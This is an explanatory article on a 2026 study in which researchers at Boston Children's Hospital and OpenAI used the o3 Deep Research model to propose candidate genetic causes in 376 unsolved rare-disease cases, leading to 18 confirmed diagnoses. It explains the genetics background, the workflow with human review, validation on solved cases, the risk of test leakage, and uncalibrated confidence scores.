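# The Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI study that led to 18 rare-disease diagnoses

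## Why can a child remain undiagnosed after genome sequencing?

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI used an AI model to re-examine 376 cases of suspected genetic disease, most of them in children, that earlier analysis had failed to solve. Jaech and colleagues published the study, *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*, in the journal *NEJM AI* on 18 June 2026. The model, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, can search the scientific literature, and it suggested possible causes for specialists to check. Eighteen cases, or 4.8%, ended in a confirmed diagnosis, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Laboratories had already sequenced these patients' DNA, so an answer can be in the data for years before anyone sees it.

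A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* that there are more than 7,000 such diseases, that 70 to 80% of them have a genetic cause, and that together they affect over 300 million people. Most doctors will never meet a patient with a given rare disease.

*Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequencing leaves 55 to 67% of these patients without a diagnosis, while OpenAI's account of the study puts the share at roughly half. At Boston Children's, the first test found a clear cause in 1,303 of 6,045 patients (21.6%), and another 34% received a finding that was uncertain or did not explain the illness. These differences probably depend a lot on which patients a hospital chooses to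 test.

Estimates of the wait for a diagnosis differ too. Chris Nicholson of OpenAI, who hosted a public talk with three of the study's authors, gave an average of six to seven years in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 4.7 years in a European survey of 6,507 patients and relatives. Half of the respondents had their diagnosis within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years, so a minority of very long searches pulls the average up. Patients whose symptoms began between the ages of two and nine waited 8.8 years on average. National data from Brazil, in *Rare diseases in Brazil*, are similarly skewed, with a mean of 6.2 years and a median of 2.9. Both datasets cover only people who eventually got a diagnosis, so they leave out patients who are still searching,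 like those in the 376 Boston cases.

### Genes, variants and inheritance

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical units called bases. It contains some 20,000 genes, stretches of DNA that cells use to make proteins and other working molecules. There is no settled count of how many genes can cause disease. Alan Beggs, who directs the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's and co-wrote the study, gives a figure of 8,000 to 9,000. Segal, McEntagart and colleagues (2026), in *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, count just over 4,800 with a convincing link to disease. Part of the gap may come from counting diseases in one case and genes in the other, since different kinds of damage to one gene can cause different diseases.

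A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, the standard human genome that laboratories use for comparison. Everyone has 3 to 4 million variants, according to *Congenital hearing loss*, a paper on genetic testing in England. Very few cause disease. A variant can be a single changed base, a few bases gained or lost, or a deletion or duplication thousands of bases long.

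People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. In a dominant disease, one damaged copy is enough to cause illness. In a recessive disease, both copies must be damaged, so two healthy parents who each carry one damaged copy can have an affected child. A *de novo* variant appears in the child but in neither parent. Everyone has some, and nearly all are harmless.

Geneticists like to work with a trio, the sequence data of a child and both biological parents, because they can see at once which variants are new in the child and whether two variants in the same gene came from different parents. *Evaluating genome sequencing strategies* analysed 335 trios with and without the parents' genomes. It found a disease-causing variant in 36.1% of cases with them and 28.8% without them.

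However, the comparison depends on good data. Segal and colleagues found an average of 71 apparent de novo variants per trio at one hospital and 406 at another, far more than anyone really has. In their earlier work, software that analyzed the whole family's raw data together had reduced the average to 3.2. Many of the false ones arise because the sequencer read part of a parent's DNA too few times to detect a variant that the parent also carries.

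Exome sequencing covers only the parts of genes that code for proteins, less than 2% of the genome, while genome sequencing covers nearly everything. Both usually read DNA in short fragments that software lines up against a reference genome, which makes large missing pieces easy to overlook. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a young man with a muscle disease caused by a deletion of 119,000 bases. An earlier test had suggested that part of his *TTN* gene was missing, but exome sequencing failed to show it.

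### From 3 billion bases to a few thousand variants

Even when the sequencing data contain the cause, an analyst still has to find it. Beggs described the search at the OpenAI event. The genome's 3 billion bases yield a table of perhaps 500,000 variants, one per row, with 20 to 30 columns on how common each variant is, which gene it might affect and whether it looks damaging. (That is well below the full 3 to 4 million variants, presumably because earlier steps have already removed some.) The analyst first removes the common variants, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe rare disease. That leaves several thousand to 10,000 variants, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes.

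So the easy step removes about 98% or more of the table, but what remains is still far too much to study row by row. Rockowitz and colleagues run a separate reanalysis programme at Boston Children's with a stricter filter, which also requires that a variant change a protein and fit a plausible pattern of inheritance. For 2,144 patients, this left 62,637 variants, or about 29 each. But a stricter filter may also remove the variant that causes the disease. *RNU4-2*, a gene that matters in several recent diagnoses, does not code for a protein, so a filter that requires a protein change would remove its variants. The responsible variant can also be missing from the patient's table before any filtering, as in a case that Segal and colleagues describe.

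Catherine Brownstein, who co-authored the study and is scientific director of the Manton Center's gene discovery group, goes through each case in a set order. She looks first at known disease genes, then at de novo variants, then at pairs with one variant from each parent, and then at large deletions and duplications. For each promising variant, she checks databases to see whether it is common or harmless, then reads the published research on the gene. Sometimes she spends several hours on a variant before realising that it can't be the cause, and then moves on to the next. No one can do this work from memory either, because even Beggs and Brownstein each know only a small, different set of genes well.

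To judge whether a gene fits, the analyst also needs a usable description of the patient. Doctors describe the same symptom in many ways, so geneticists translate a patient's phenotype, meaning the observable features, into codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). Weakness and foot drop, for example, have separate codes. Software can then compare the patient's codes with the features reported for each disease gene. A person has to choose the codes, however, which Nguyen and colleagues point out takes a lot of labour. A young child's list may also be incomplete because some features of the disease haven't appeared yet.

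### How laboratories grade a variant

A rare variant in a plausible gene is still only a candidate. To decide whether it causes disease, laboratories follow the ACMG/AMP criteria. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) set these out for two American professional bodies. ACMG is the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and AMP is the Association for Molecular Pathology. The criteria define 28 types of evidence, including how rare the variant is, what it probably does to the protein, and whether affected relatives carry it too. Specified combinations of evidence lead to one of five grades: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Only the first two count as a cause of disease. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a threshold the committee itself called arbitrary, as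 *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* recounts.

A variant of uncertain significance can have anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of being harmful, according to the ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). About a third of reports from multi-gene tests include at least one such variant. When laboratories later reclassify these variants, 75 to 95% of them move towards benign, so a family that takes an uncertain variant for the answer will more often than not be wrong. Testing parents or other relatives, or measuring what the variant does in cells, can help settle whether it is harmful. The professional bodies are preparing a points-based successor to the 2015 classification rules that splits the uncertain category into high, middle and low. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft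 on 30 variants in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. For 28 of them, over 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or benign.

The grade describes the variant, and a pathogenic variant may not be the cause of the patient's illness. Brownstein and colleagues describe a four-year-old boy with nemaline myopathy, a disease of muscle weakness. A test in 2021 found a pathogenic variant in one copy of his *RYR1* gene. His healthy father had it too, and this type of damage to *RYR1* generally causes disease only when both copies have it, so it didn't explain the boy's condition. The same test found a variant of uncertain significance in another gene, *KLHL40*, also from the father. The team later established that both of the boy's copies of *KLHL40* carried a variant, and RNA evidence supported the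 diagnosis of *KLHL40*-related disease.

Laboratories share their grades through ClinVar, a public archive hosted by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It holds over 4 million variants. Of these, 78% have only one entry, which suggests to Mighton and colleagues that most have been found in just one person. The entries vary in reliability, and *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* treats the archive as a useful reference rather than a gold standard. ClinVar is updated weekly, with several thousand changes of grade, according to *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making*.

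When research turns up a specific variant, doctors in the programme at Boston Children's tell the patient about it only after a clinical laboratory has confirmed it. In the United States, a laboratory needs certification under a federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), before it may issue results for patient care. Research data can contain mix-ups and other errors. In one of the cases that Segal and colleagues reanalysed, the software's top suggestion was a variant in *SHANK3* that seemed to be present in both of the patient's copies of the gene. The team dismissed it because neither parent had it and few sequencing reads supported it.

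### Why the same genome can give a new answer

"The genome may not change, but the information is changing constantly," Brownstein said at the OpenAI event. Reanalysis applies newer knowledge or methods to existing sequence data. Segal and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge that can lead to a diagnosis.

The most obvious reason is that the gene responsible has not yet been linked to a disease. One of the researchers' patients could not have been diagnosed, however careful the analysis, until a study across 88 centres linked *RNU4-2* to a condition now called ReNU syndrome. A targeted test then found a de novo variant in that gene.

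Researchers may also learn that a known disease gene causes a wider range of symptoms than they had thought. In 2021 a laboratory found a de novo variant in the *NOTCH3* gene of a patient with nerve damage and many other problems. At the time, doctors associated the gene mainly with an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels, which didn't match the patient's symptoms. Brownstein and colleagues now think the variant may partly explain those symptoms.

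New information can be about the variant itself. Specialists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center diagnosed one patient because the literature contained five other cases with the same variant in the gene *GRIN2B*. The patient's symptoms can also change. A child who had only delayed speech when tested may later develop seizures, which point to different genes.

Some undiagnosed cases can be solved without new scientific discoveries. A patient's test results, family history and symptoms often sit in separate databases with different identifiers and vocabularies. According to OpenAI's account of the study, even specialists can miss a diagnosis when nobody combines this information. Better software can also find variants in old data that earlier programs overlooked.

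### Why reanalysis seldom happens

Few geneticists dispute that unsolved cases should be reanalyzed. Segal and colleagues call periodic reassessment the best care for these patients, and published reanalysis projects have produced diagnoses in 2 to 31% of cases. The ACMG has guidance on reanalysis, and *Addendum* (Reddi, Avenarius and colleagues, 2024) adds to it.

In practice, Rockowitz and colleagues found that only 6.9% of Boston Children's patients whose first test took place after April 2019 had received a reanalysis from the testing laboratory at a doctor's request. Among patients whose notes mentioned reanalysis, only 15% got one, though a keyword search identified those notes, so some may not record a firm plan. Reanalysis was more common among white, non-Hispanic patients (9%) than among patients of other recorded backgrounds (5%). Boston Children's is a leading children's hospital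 with an unusually strong genetics department, so it seems unlikely that ordinary hospitals do much better.

The obstacles to reanalysis are mostly practical. The testing laboratory usually keeps the raw sequence data while the hospital keeps the patient's clinical record, and the laboratory generally won't reanalyze the data unless a doctor asks. Insurers don't always pay for reanalysis. Doctors change jobs and families move. Of 28 laboratories in a survey that Rockowitz and colleagues cite, only one did any automated reanalysis. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports that genomics staff in Australia had similar trouble with costs, scarce specialists and long waiting lists.

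About 5,000 families have enrolled with the Manton Center, and Beggs estimates that perhaps 2,000 of them still have no diagnosis.

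## How did the researchers and the model divide the work?

The Manton Center has taken on such families since 2008, when Boston Children's Hospital set it up in partnership with the Manton Foundation. The center is a network of clinicians and scientists from across the hospital, which calls it a virtual center. Catherine Brownstein said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*, that doctors in every department refer patients whose illness looks genetic but whose tests have found nothing, and that patients can also refer themselves. The center collects the medical records and all earlier genetic results, and a team from several specialties reviews the case again. Sometimes the team sequences the patient a second time or tries a newer method.

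The cases have become harder. When Brownstein started at the hospital in 2011, an exome cost almost $4,000, so doctors ordered one only for patients who seemed very likely to have a genetic disease, and about 80% of those patients got a diagnosis. By the time of the interview, she had seen the test priced at $160. Other hospitals and companies now solve the easier cases, and Brownstein put the center's success rate at around 10%. Both percentages are rough figures from memory, but they indicate how difficult the study's cases were likely to be.

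Brownstein and Beggs hold posts at Harvard Medical School as well as at Boston Children's, so "Harvard" in reports of the study refers at least partly to the same people. The third author at the OpenAI event, Suyash Shringarpure, works for OpenAI. Shringarpure is a statistical geneticist with a doctorate in machine learning, and came to OpenAI from the genetic testing company 23andMe. (The Brownstein in many news stories about the study is someone else: John Brownstein, the hospital's Chief Innovation Officer.)

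### Where the project and its money came from

Catherine Brownstein was working with OpenAI before the company set up the research programme that covered the project. OpenAI had given her one of its ChatGPT Pro grants, which it announced along with o1 pro, a reasoning model that came before o3. According to The Cognitive Revolution, she used OpenAI's models to sort through research papers and gave the company feedback on the models.

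On 4 March 2025, OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 institutions that included Harvard and Boston Children's. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) lists a project by Harvard and Boston Children's researchers to speed up diagnosis, especially of rare diseases. The week after the launch, Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported that Catherine Brownstein had received one of the NextGenAI grants. She told the paper that she had been working with an OpenAI engineer and that they already had potential diagnoses for "a handful" of patients.

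OpenAI's $50 million commitment was for the whole consortium, as its announcement and the Crimson both show, and it included computing credits and access to OpenAI's models as well as cash. Some trade reports have since greatly overstated the hospital's funding. Çelebi (2026), in *Harvard and Boston Children's use AI to revisit unsolved genetic cases*, wrote that OpenAI had committed the full sum to AI work at Boston Children's, and TechBriefly (2026) linked it to the hospital's collaboration with OpenAI. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, but OpenAI's announcement didn't break the sum down, so the hospital's actual share could be quite different.

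The same trade reports mention more than 40 rare-disease diagnoses at the hospital. That figure comes from an OpenAI customer story, *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), published three weeks before the paper. It refers to the hospital's work on a "co-pilot geneticist", and the story doesn't define what counts as a diagnosis. The figure shouldn't be added to the study's 18 or used in place of it.

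In their abstract, Jaech and colleagues credit the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development "and others" for funding the study, and OpenAI acknowledges that it helped fund the work. A later grant for the next stage comes from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also built the model and employed at least one of the paper's authors. Its involvement is a good reason to want a test by people with no stake in the result, but less of a reason to doubt the individual diagnoses, because each one had to pass checks that didn't depend on the model.

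### What the model received

Of the 376 cases, 200 were sudden unexpected deaths in pediatrics (SUDP), meaning deaths of children that the first investigation could not explain. Another 100 patients had neurodevelopmental conditions, 61 had neuromuscular disease, and 15 had developed psychosis in childhood or adolescence. Beggs said at the OpenAI event that the center had accumulated 10 to 15 years of data. The team had last looked at the data for many cases years earlier and had never had the chance to go back.

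A hypothetical case illustrates the workflow from start to finish. A ten-year-old girl has muscle weakness and foot drop. Her parents are healthy, and exome sequencing of all three has found no cause.

The team first assembles a packet of the girl's information with her identity removed. According to OpenAI, the packet held the patient's HPO terms, age and sex, any descriptive diagnosis from the doctors, and the filtered variant table. Jaech and colleagues also list clinicians' notes among the inputs, but OpenAI describes these as occasional. For many patients, then, the model probably had a list of codes rather than the full history a doctor would have had. In the girl's case, it might have the codes for weakness and foot drop but no information about which came first or how fast they got worse.

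The variant table was much more detailed, listing each variant's rarity, its likely effect on the protein, and any grade in ClinVar. The model's input could therefore include a pathogenic grade that another laboratory had already given a variant.

The table also recorded the quality of the sequencing signal in each available family member, and most cases included both parents. Signal quality affects how strong a candidate a variant is. If the girl has a rare variant and plenty of good reads from both parents don't show it, the variant is probably de novo and a good candidate. If there are only a few reads from her father, it may only look de novo because the reads missed it in him, so it is a weaker candidate.

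Shringarpure said that the team spent "a lot of effort" curating the data before the model received it, and that the model was given perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 variants. People had also curated the list of symptoms. An audience member asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from having the right data in one place. Shringarpure said that data integration was "definitely important" but didn't estimate the share of each. Some of the credit for the 18 diagnoses therefore belongs to the people who prepared the data, though it's hard to say how much.

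### The prompt and the search

The model received the packet and a prompt that Brownstein and Beggs helped design. OpenAI's researchers asked them what problem to set, what kind of answer would be useful, and what mistakes the model should avoid. One such mistake was trusting variants supported by very few sequencing reads, which human analysts also do. The team improved the prompt by testing it on cases with known diagnoses.

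The model's main instruction was to propose the most plausible molecular explanation for the patient's illness and show the evidence for it. Beggs described this as asking the model to "intersect" the patient's clinical features with the genes in the variant table, using what is known about which genes cause which features. For the girl, that means looking in her table for a damaged gene whose known disease involves both weakness and foot drop. This is difficult because many genes can cause weakness, some of the relevant papers may describe only one or two patients, and the features of a disease vary between patients.

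OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) describes o3 Deep Research as a publicly available research version of ChatGPT. It can look up papers while it works on a case, which can help when a link between a gene and a disease is too new or too obscure for the model to have learned reliably in training.

Searching the literature is also slow for people. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025), which applies AI to the same problem, notes that finding and combining technical information takes a long time, particularly when it calls for specialist knowledge. At the OpenAI event, Brownstein said that people searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers, get tired and feel they have done a great job when they reach page four of the results. In one case, she said, the model's search went to page 30.

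The resulting report usually lists between two and six candidates, according to Beggs, who said that "maybe none is the right answer". This doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, in which the prompt asked for one cause in a single gene. The model probably gave a leading candidate and some alternatives. It also scored its own confidence, and the reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to review first. OpenAI says these scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 did not mean an 85% chance of being right.

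For the girl, several thousand variants have now become perhaps four. The analyst can give each of them a proper look.

### Why ask for an explanation?

Jaech and colleagues call their approach "explanation-first". It differs from the software that geneticists have used for years to prioritise genes. Such programs typically score each gene on how well its known disease fits the patient's HPO terms and how damaging the patient's variants look, then rank the genes by score. This is useful for a first pass, but if the girl's analyst gets a list of 50 scored genes, she or he still has most of the reading to do, checking whether each gene deserves its place, starting from the top.

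The team asked the model for a written argument that connected the patient's clinical features, the inheritance pattern, the evidence about the variant and the scientific literature. Shringarpure said the aim was to give a person a list with convincing evidence, so that the model wouldn't be "just a black box nominating a gene".

In the girl's case, such an argument might run as follows. One of her genes has a rare variant that cuts the protein short. Neither parent has the variant, and one damaged copy of this gene is enough to cause disease. Two published papers describe children with the same kind of damage, and both children had weakness that began in the feet.

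A reviewer can check each of these claims separately, but would have much less to check if given only a score. The table will show whether the parents' data are good enough to rule the variant out. The papers may describe a different kind of damage, or adults with a different disease. If a claim that the argument depends on is false, the reviewer can drop the candidate.

Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, writes that the model presents its "chain of reasoning" to the geneticists. The model's report is probably more safely treated as an argument written for a reader, since a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. This matters less for diagnosis, because if the variant is real and the papers support the link, the candidate is a good one however the model picked it.

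A fluent, well-referenced written argument for the wrong gene might persuade a reader in a way that listing the gene third in a ranking would not. How well the method works therefore depends heavily on the people who check the output.

### From candidate to diagnosis

At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate and resolved disagreements by consensus. They could see the model's confidence scores during the review, which may have influenced them.

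Brownstein wants more than one kind of expert on a case, partly because of an international competition planned in 2014. In the podcast interview, she recalled that the organisers gave 23 teams the data of three undiagnosed families, and that two of the families got a diagnosis. Teams that mixed clinicians, genetic counsellors and researchers did better than teams made up only of bioinformatics specialists. She expects the same when one contributor is a language model.

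The reviewers graded the variants under the ACMG/AMP criteria, and applied them the same way however good the model's argument for a variant was. If they grade the girl's variant as being of "uncertain significance", her case stays unsolved unless further testing can settle the question. If they grade it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a CLIA-certified laboratory has to confirm that she has it before the clinical team can give the family the result. In one of the study's neuromuscular cases, a genetic counsellor from the Manton Center gave the family the result by telephone.

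Jaech and colleagues defined what would count as a diagnosis before the study began. The variant had to be pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a CLIA-certified laboratory had to confirm it, and the family had to receive the result. They set these criteria in advance because researchers may be inclined to relax their standards after seeing promising candidates.

The definition is strict in most respects. It excludes strong candidates with too little evidence and new ideas about what a gene does. It would also exclude a correct answer that never reached the family. The model may therefore have pointed to the right gene in somewhat more than 18 cases.

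The definition leaves room for judgement in other ways. A patient can carry a pathogenic variant that doesn't explain the illness, as the boy with the *RYR1* variant did. The experts decided whether a variant fit the patient, and OpenAI's version of the definition requires their review. The definition also doesn't require the diagnosis to be new. A case could still count if another laboratory had already diagnosed the patient but the result wasn't in the researchers' records.

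### What the model did not do

Before the model was used, doctors examined the patients, laboratories sequenced their DNA, and existing software turned the raw data into a list of variants and filtered it. The model added to these systems rather than replacing them. OpenAI says the model "did not diagnose any patient or make any clinical decision".

This limited what the model could find. If the software or the filter had lost the girl's variant, the model would have had no direct way of finding it. The model did once infer a missing piece of a chromosome from a run of poor-quality data, but that was unusual. Mistakes in the HPO terms would also carry over, because the model couldn't examine the girl or ask her parents when she first began to trip.

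People made the final decision on every candidate. They graded the variants, chose and carried out the follow-up tests, decided what to tell each family, and remained responsible for treatment.

The model took over the work between these two stages, which involves going through thousands of variants, reading about the genes and making a case for the best few. This is a small part of the process, but it takes analysts a lot of time. Brownstein told Spichak that she spent six years on a single family during her doctorate. She now finds it "much, much quicker" to start from a variant the model has already picked out, though the researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

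## How did the model do on cases whose diagnosis was known?

Experts would have to check the model's proposals, so the team first tested whether they were worth checking. They ran the model on patients whose diagnosis they already knew, without giving it the answer, and compared its proposals with the known diagnoses. Catherine Brownstein told Spichak that she was sceptical at first, and the model did seem to do poorly on the early cases.

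### Improving the prompt

At the OpenAI event, Shringarpure said the team gave the model solved cases, looked for recurring mistakes with Brownstein and Beggs, and added warnings about them to the prompt. Then they ran the cases again. The authors describe no retraining of the model, so the improvement seems to have come from better instructions.

He gave the example of sequencing depth, the number of times the machine reads a given position in the DNA. Single reads contain errors, so laboratories want many reads of each position. *Ocular and Systemic Phenotyping of Bardet–Biedel Syndrome Type 7 (BBS7)* reports an average depth of 65 reads for one patient's exome, with at least 20 reads for more than 91% of the targeted bases. If a patient carries a variant on one of two gene copies, about half the reads should show it. A variant that appears in 30 of 60 reads is convincing, but one that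 appears in only one of five could easily be an error.

Low depth in a parent can also make an inherited variant look new in the child. Each read comes from one of the parent's two copies, more or less at random. If the parent carries the variant on one copy, the chance that four reads all come from the other copy is one in 16. With 20 reads, it is about one in a million. So if 1,000 inherited variants lie at positions where the parent who carries them has only four reads, around 60 will look new in the child. A model that takes the table at face value will treat those 60 as strong candidates. Telling it to check the depth first removes most of them.

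As the team added instructions of this kind, the share of solved cases the model got right rose to roughly 80 to 90%. Shringarpure said that at that point they thought the output was worth an analyst's time.

### The case the clinicians had wrong

Brownstein's own turning point came when the model got 19 of 20 solved cases right. When the team looked again at the remaining case, they found that the patient had two things going on. The model had picked up both, while the clinicians had been looking at only one variant. "We were wrong," she told Spichak, who therefore gives the final score as 20 out of 20.

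This story shows a weakness in testing a model on solved cases. The answer counted as correct is whatever the experts concluded at the time, and experts tend to stop once they have found a variant that explains most of the illness. They may see any remaining symptom as an unusual feature of the same disease. Brownstein expects more second diagnoses to turn up as geneticists get better at working out which variant causes which symptom.

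But the score of 20 out of 20 deserves some caution. The team rechecked the case where the model disagreed with them, but neither Brownstein nor Spichak mentions rechecking the 19 where it agreed. Some of those patients could also have a second diagnosis that both the clinicians and the model missed. If people correct the recorded diagnoses only where the model seems to have failed, its score can only go up. Nineteen out of 20 is probably the fairer score, though even that wasn't a first attempt, because it came after the early faltering.

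### Three larger sets

OpenAI reports results for three sets of solved cases. It doesn't explain whether the 20 early cases were among them.

| Solved cases | What the model had to get right | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cases, a variety of rare conditions | Gene and variant, in both of two runs | 48 (94%) | 84–98% |
| 57 cases of neuromuscular disease | Diagnosis, in both of two runs | 45 (79%) | 67–88% |
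| 15 long-read genomes | Gene | 15 (100%) | 80–100% |
| The same 15 genomes | Both disease-causing alleles | 12 (80%) | 55–93% |

OpenAI gives the counts. The intervals are calculated from those counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method, and indicate how much chance could have affected each percentage. A method that fails one time in five could still get a perfect score on 15 genomes.

The model did noticeably worse on neuromuscular disease, and the gap is probably too large to be luck. OpenAI doesn't give a reason. One likely explanation is that many genes cause muscle weakness, so symptoms narrow down the cause less than they would for a child with, say, an unusual combination of heart, eye and kidney problems. The gap matters because 61 of the unsolved patients had neuromuscular disease, and for them 79% is a better guide to the model's ability than 94%.

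### Why run each case twice?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses among likely next words partly at random. A model that searches the literature may also open different papers each time. A single correct answer might therefore be luck.

The team counted a case as correct in the first two sets only if both runs got it right. Under this strict standard, a model that is right 90% of the time on a single run would score only 81% if its errors fell at random. The errors won't be fully random, since some cases are consistently easy and others consistently hard. Still, the model may have got some of the 12 neuromuscular cases outside the 45 right on one of the two runs. Its single-run accuracy on the neuromuscular set was therefore at least 79% and perhaps a good deal higher.

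Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts. Both runs use the same model, prompt and table, so a misleading entry in the table can cause the same error in both. Running a case twice exposes answers that change between runs but misses errors that repeat.

Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a new prompt is better. *A model context protocol–enabled framework for LLM-driven somatic mutation analysis*, which applies language models to tumour mutations, tested five wordings of each prompt but ran each only once per task and model. It acknowledges that this can't fully separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. On a set of 51 cases, two more correct answers raise the score by about four percentage points, so researchers could easily credit a prompt edit for a gain that was partly luck.

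### The right gene with half the evidence

In three of the 15 long-read genomes, the model named the right gene but not both alleles. An allele is the version of a gene, or of one position in the DNA, that a person has on a particular copy. In a recessive disease, the two damaged copies often carry different variants, so a complete diagnosis has to name two alleles.

Finding two rare variants in one gene isn't enough either. If both are on the same copy of the gene, the other copy still works and the person is usually a healthy carrier. *Gene2Phenotype* describes filtering software that, for a recessive disease, reports any gene with two single-copy variants. Some of these reports are false alarms because both variants are on the same copy. The developers accept these for now because most sequence data doesn't show which variants are on the same copy.

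Long-read sequencing can often show whether two variants are on different copies of a gene. Standard machines read DNA in pieces of about 150 bases, while the typical long read in recent work by Brownstein and colleagues at the Manton Center covered 15,000 to 18,000. If two variants lie 5,000 bases apart, no short read can cover both positions, but a long read can. If that read contains only one of the variants, they are probably on different copies. Trio data can often settle the question too. Long reads are also better at revealing large deletions and rearrangements.

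OpenAI doesn't explain what went wrong in the three incomplete cases. Perhaps the second variant was a type that the table described poorly. Knowing the right gene gets an analyst most of the way to an answer, because searching one gene for a second variant is far less work than searching the genome. But it may not be enough for a laboratory, since one damaged copy doesn't establish a recessive disease.

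### Practice questions and exam questions

Researchers who build a predictive system normally develop it on some of their cases and keep the rest for a final test, because a system adjusted to do well on certain cases will do somewhat better on those than on new ones. OpenAI says the evaluations on solved cases "aided in prompt development" and doesn't mention a set that the team kept untouched. The 94% and 79% are therefore probably somewhat higher than the model would score on new cases.

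It is hard to say how much this inflates the scores. A prompt is a page or so of instructions, and a warning about read depth is good advice for any genome, so the team can't have fitted the prompt to 51 patients as tightly as training can fit a model with billions of parameters. The order of events isn't public, and a fall from 94% to 79% is roughly what one would expect if the team tuned the prompt on the mixed cases and then tried it on the neuromuscular ones, or if neuromuscular disease is harder to diagnose.

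The second worry is that the model can search the web. Geneticists publish many of the cases they solve, and a case report usually contains everything needed to recognise the patient. Brownstein and colleagues, for example, give each patient's age, sex, symptoms, test history and exact variant positions. That paper came out only weeks before the study, too late to have helped, but there are many older reports like it. If the model had the patient's variants and found such a report, it could give the right diagnosis without working it out. The report might also have been in the model's training data, in which case it would not need to search.

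The ClinVar grades in the model's table were a subtler leak, since the correct variant may have been graded "pathogenic" only because somebody had already solved that case. Results from another program, *aiDIVA*, suggest that database entries help. It placed the right variant in its top three in 97.4% of solved cases when most of the variants were already in databases, in 93.3% of newer cases whose variants were absent from them, and in 83.9% when it used no database information.

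A geneticist would want the model to find a paper about another child with the same variant. Looking things up skews the test only when the paper or database entry is about the test patient, because an unsolved patient normally has no such paper to find. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team left out published cases or checked the model's sources for them. A cleaner test would use patients diagnosed very recently, before anyone had published the case or shared the variant.

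The model's 94% success rate on solved cases would be a poor guide to how often it will find a diagnosis in unsolved ones, even if the test had been perfectly clean. Every solved case has an answer, and the data were good enough for somebody to find it. Many of the 376 unsolved cases may have no single-gene cause, or a cause that is missing from the table.

### What did a confidence score of 85 mean?

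Across the solved cases, the model's mean minimum confidence score was 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or "unknown" ones. "Minimum" presumably means the lower of the two runs' scores, so a case with scores of 92 and 80 counts as 80.

That wide gap gave the reviewers a sensible order in which to read. But averages can hide exceptions. For example, four wrong answers with scores of 20, 25, 30 and 93 would average 42, and the one with 93 would be among the first read. The real average for wrong answers probably comes from fewer than 20 cases, so it could include one or two confident mistakes.

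The scores were also not calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the answers were right. With calibrated scores, about 90% of the answers scored 90 would be correct. Suppose instead that six of ten answers scored 90 are right, and one of ten scored 40. The scores are still useful for sorting, because the higher-scored answers are right more often, but an answer scored 90 has a 60% chance of being right rather than 90%.

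Moving from solved to unsolved cases makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a score above 80 to nine in ten of its right answers and one in ten of its wrong ones. In 100 solved cases where it is right 90 times, 81 right answers and one wrong answer will score above 80, so a high score almost guarantees that the answer is right. In 200 unsolved cases where it is right only ten times, nine right answers will score above 80, but so will 19 of the 190 wrong ones. A high score now means about a one-in-three chance of being right, even though the model scores right and wrong answers the same way as before. A reviewer who starts with those 28 cases will still find nine of the ten right answers without reading the other 172.

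## What were the 18 diagnoses, and how many were new?

After the tests on solved cases, the team ran the model on the 376 unsolved ones, which fell into four groups. Jaech and colleagues give these results:

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% |
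| Sudden unexpected death (SUDP) | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
| All cases | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9–7.5% |

All 18 diagnoses were new to the Manton Center's research records. But other institutions had almost certainly diagnosed seven of the patients already, which leaves 11 diagnoses that were new to everyone.

### Four groups with different odds

The researchers calculated the intervals with the exact binomial method. The sudden-death group, for example, had two diagnoses in 200 cases. The upper limit is 3.6% because, if that were the workflow's true success rate on such cases, the team would expect about seven diagnoses and would get two or fewer only about one time in 40. The lower limit is the rate at which two or more diagnoses would be equally unlikely.

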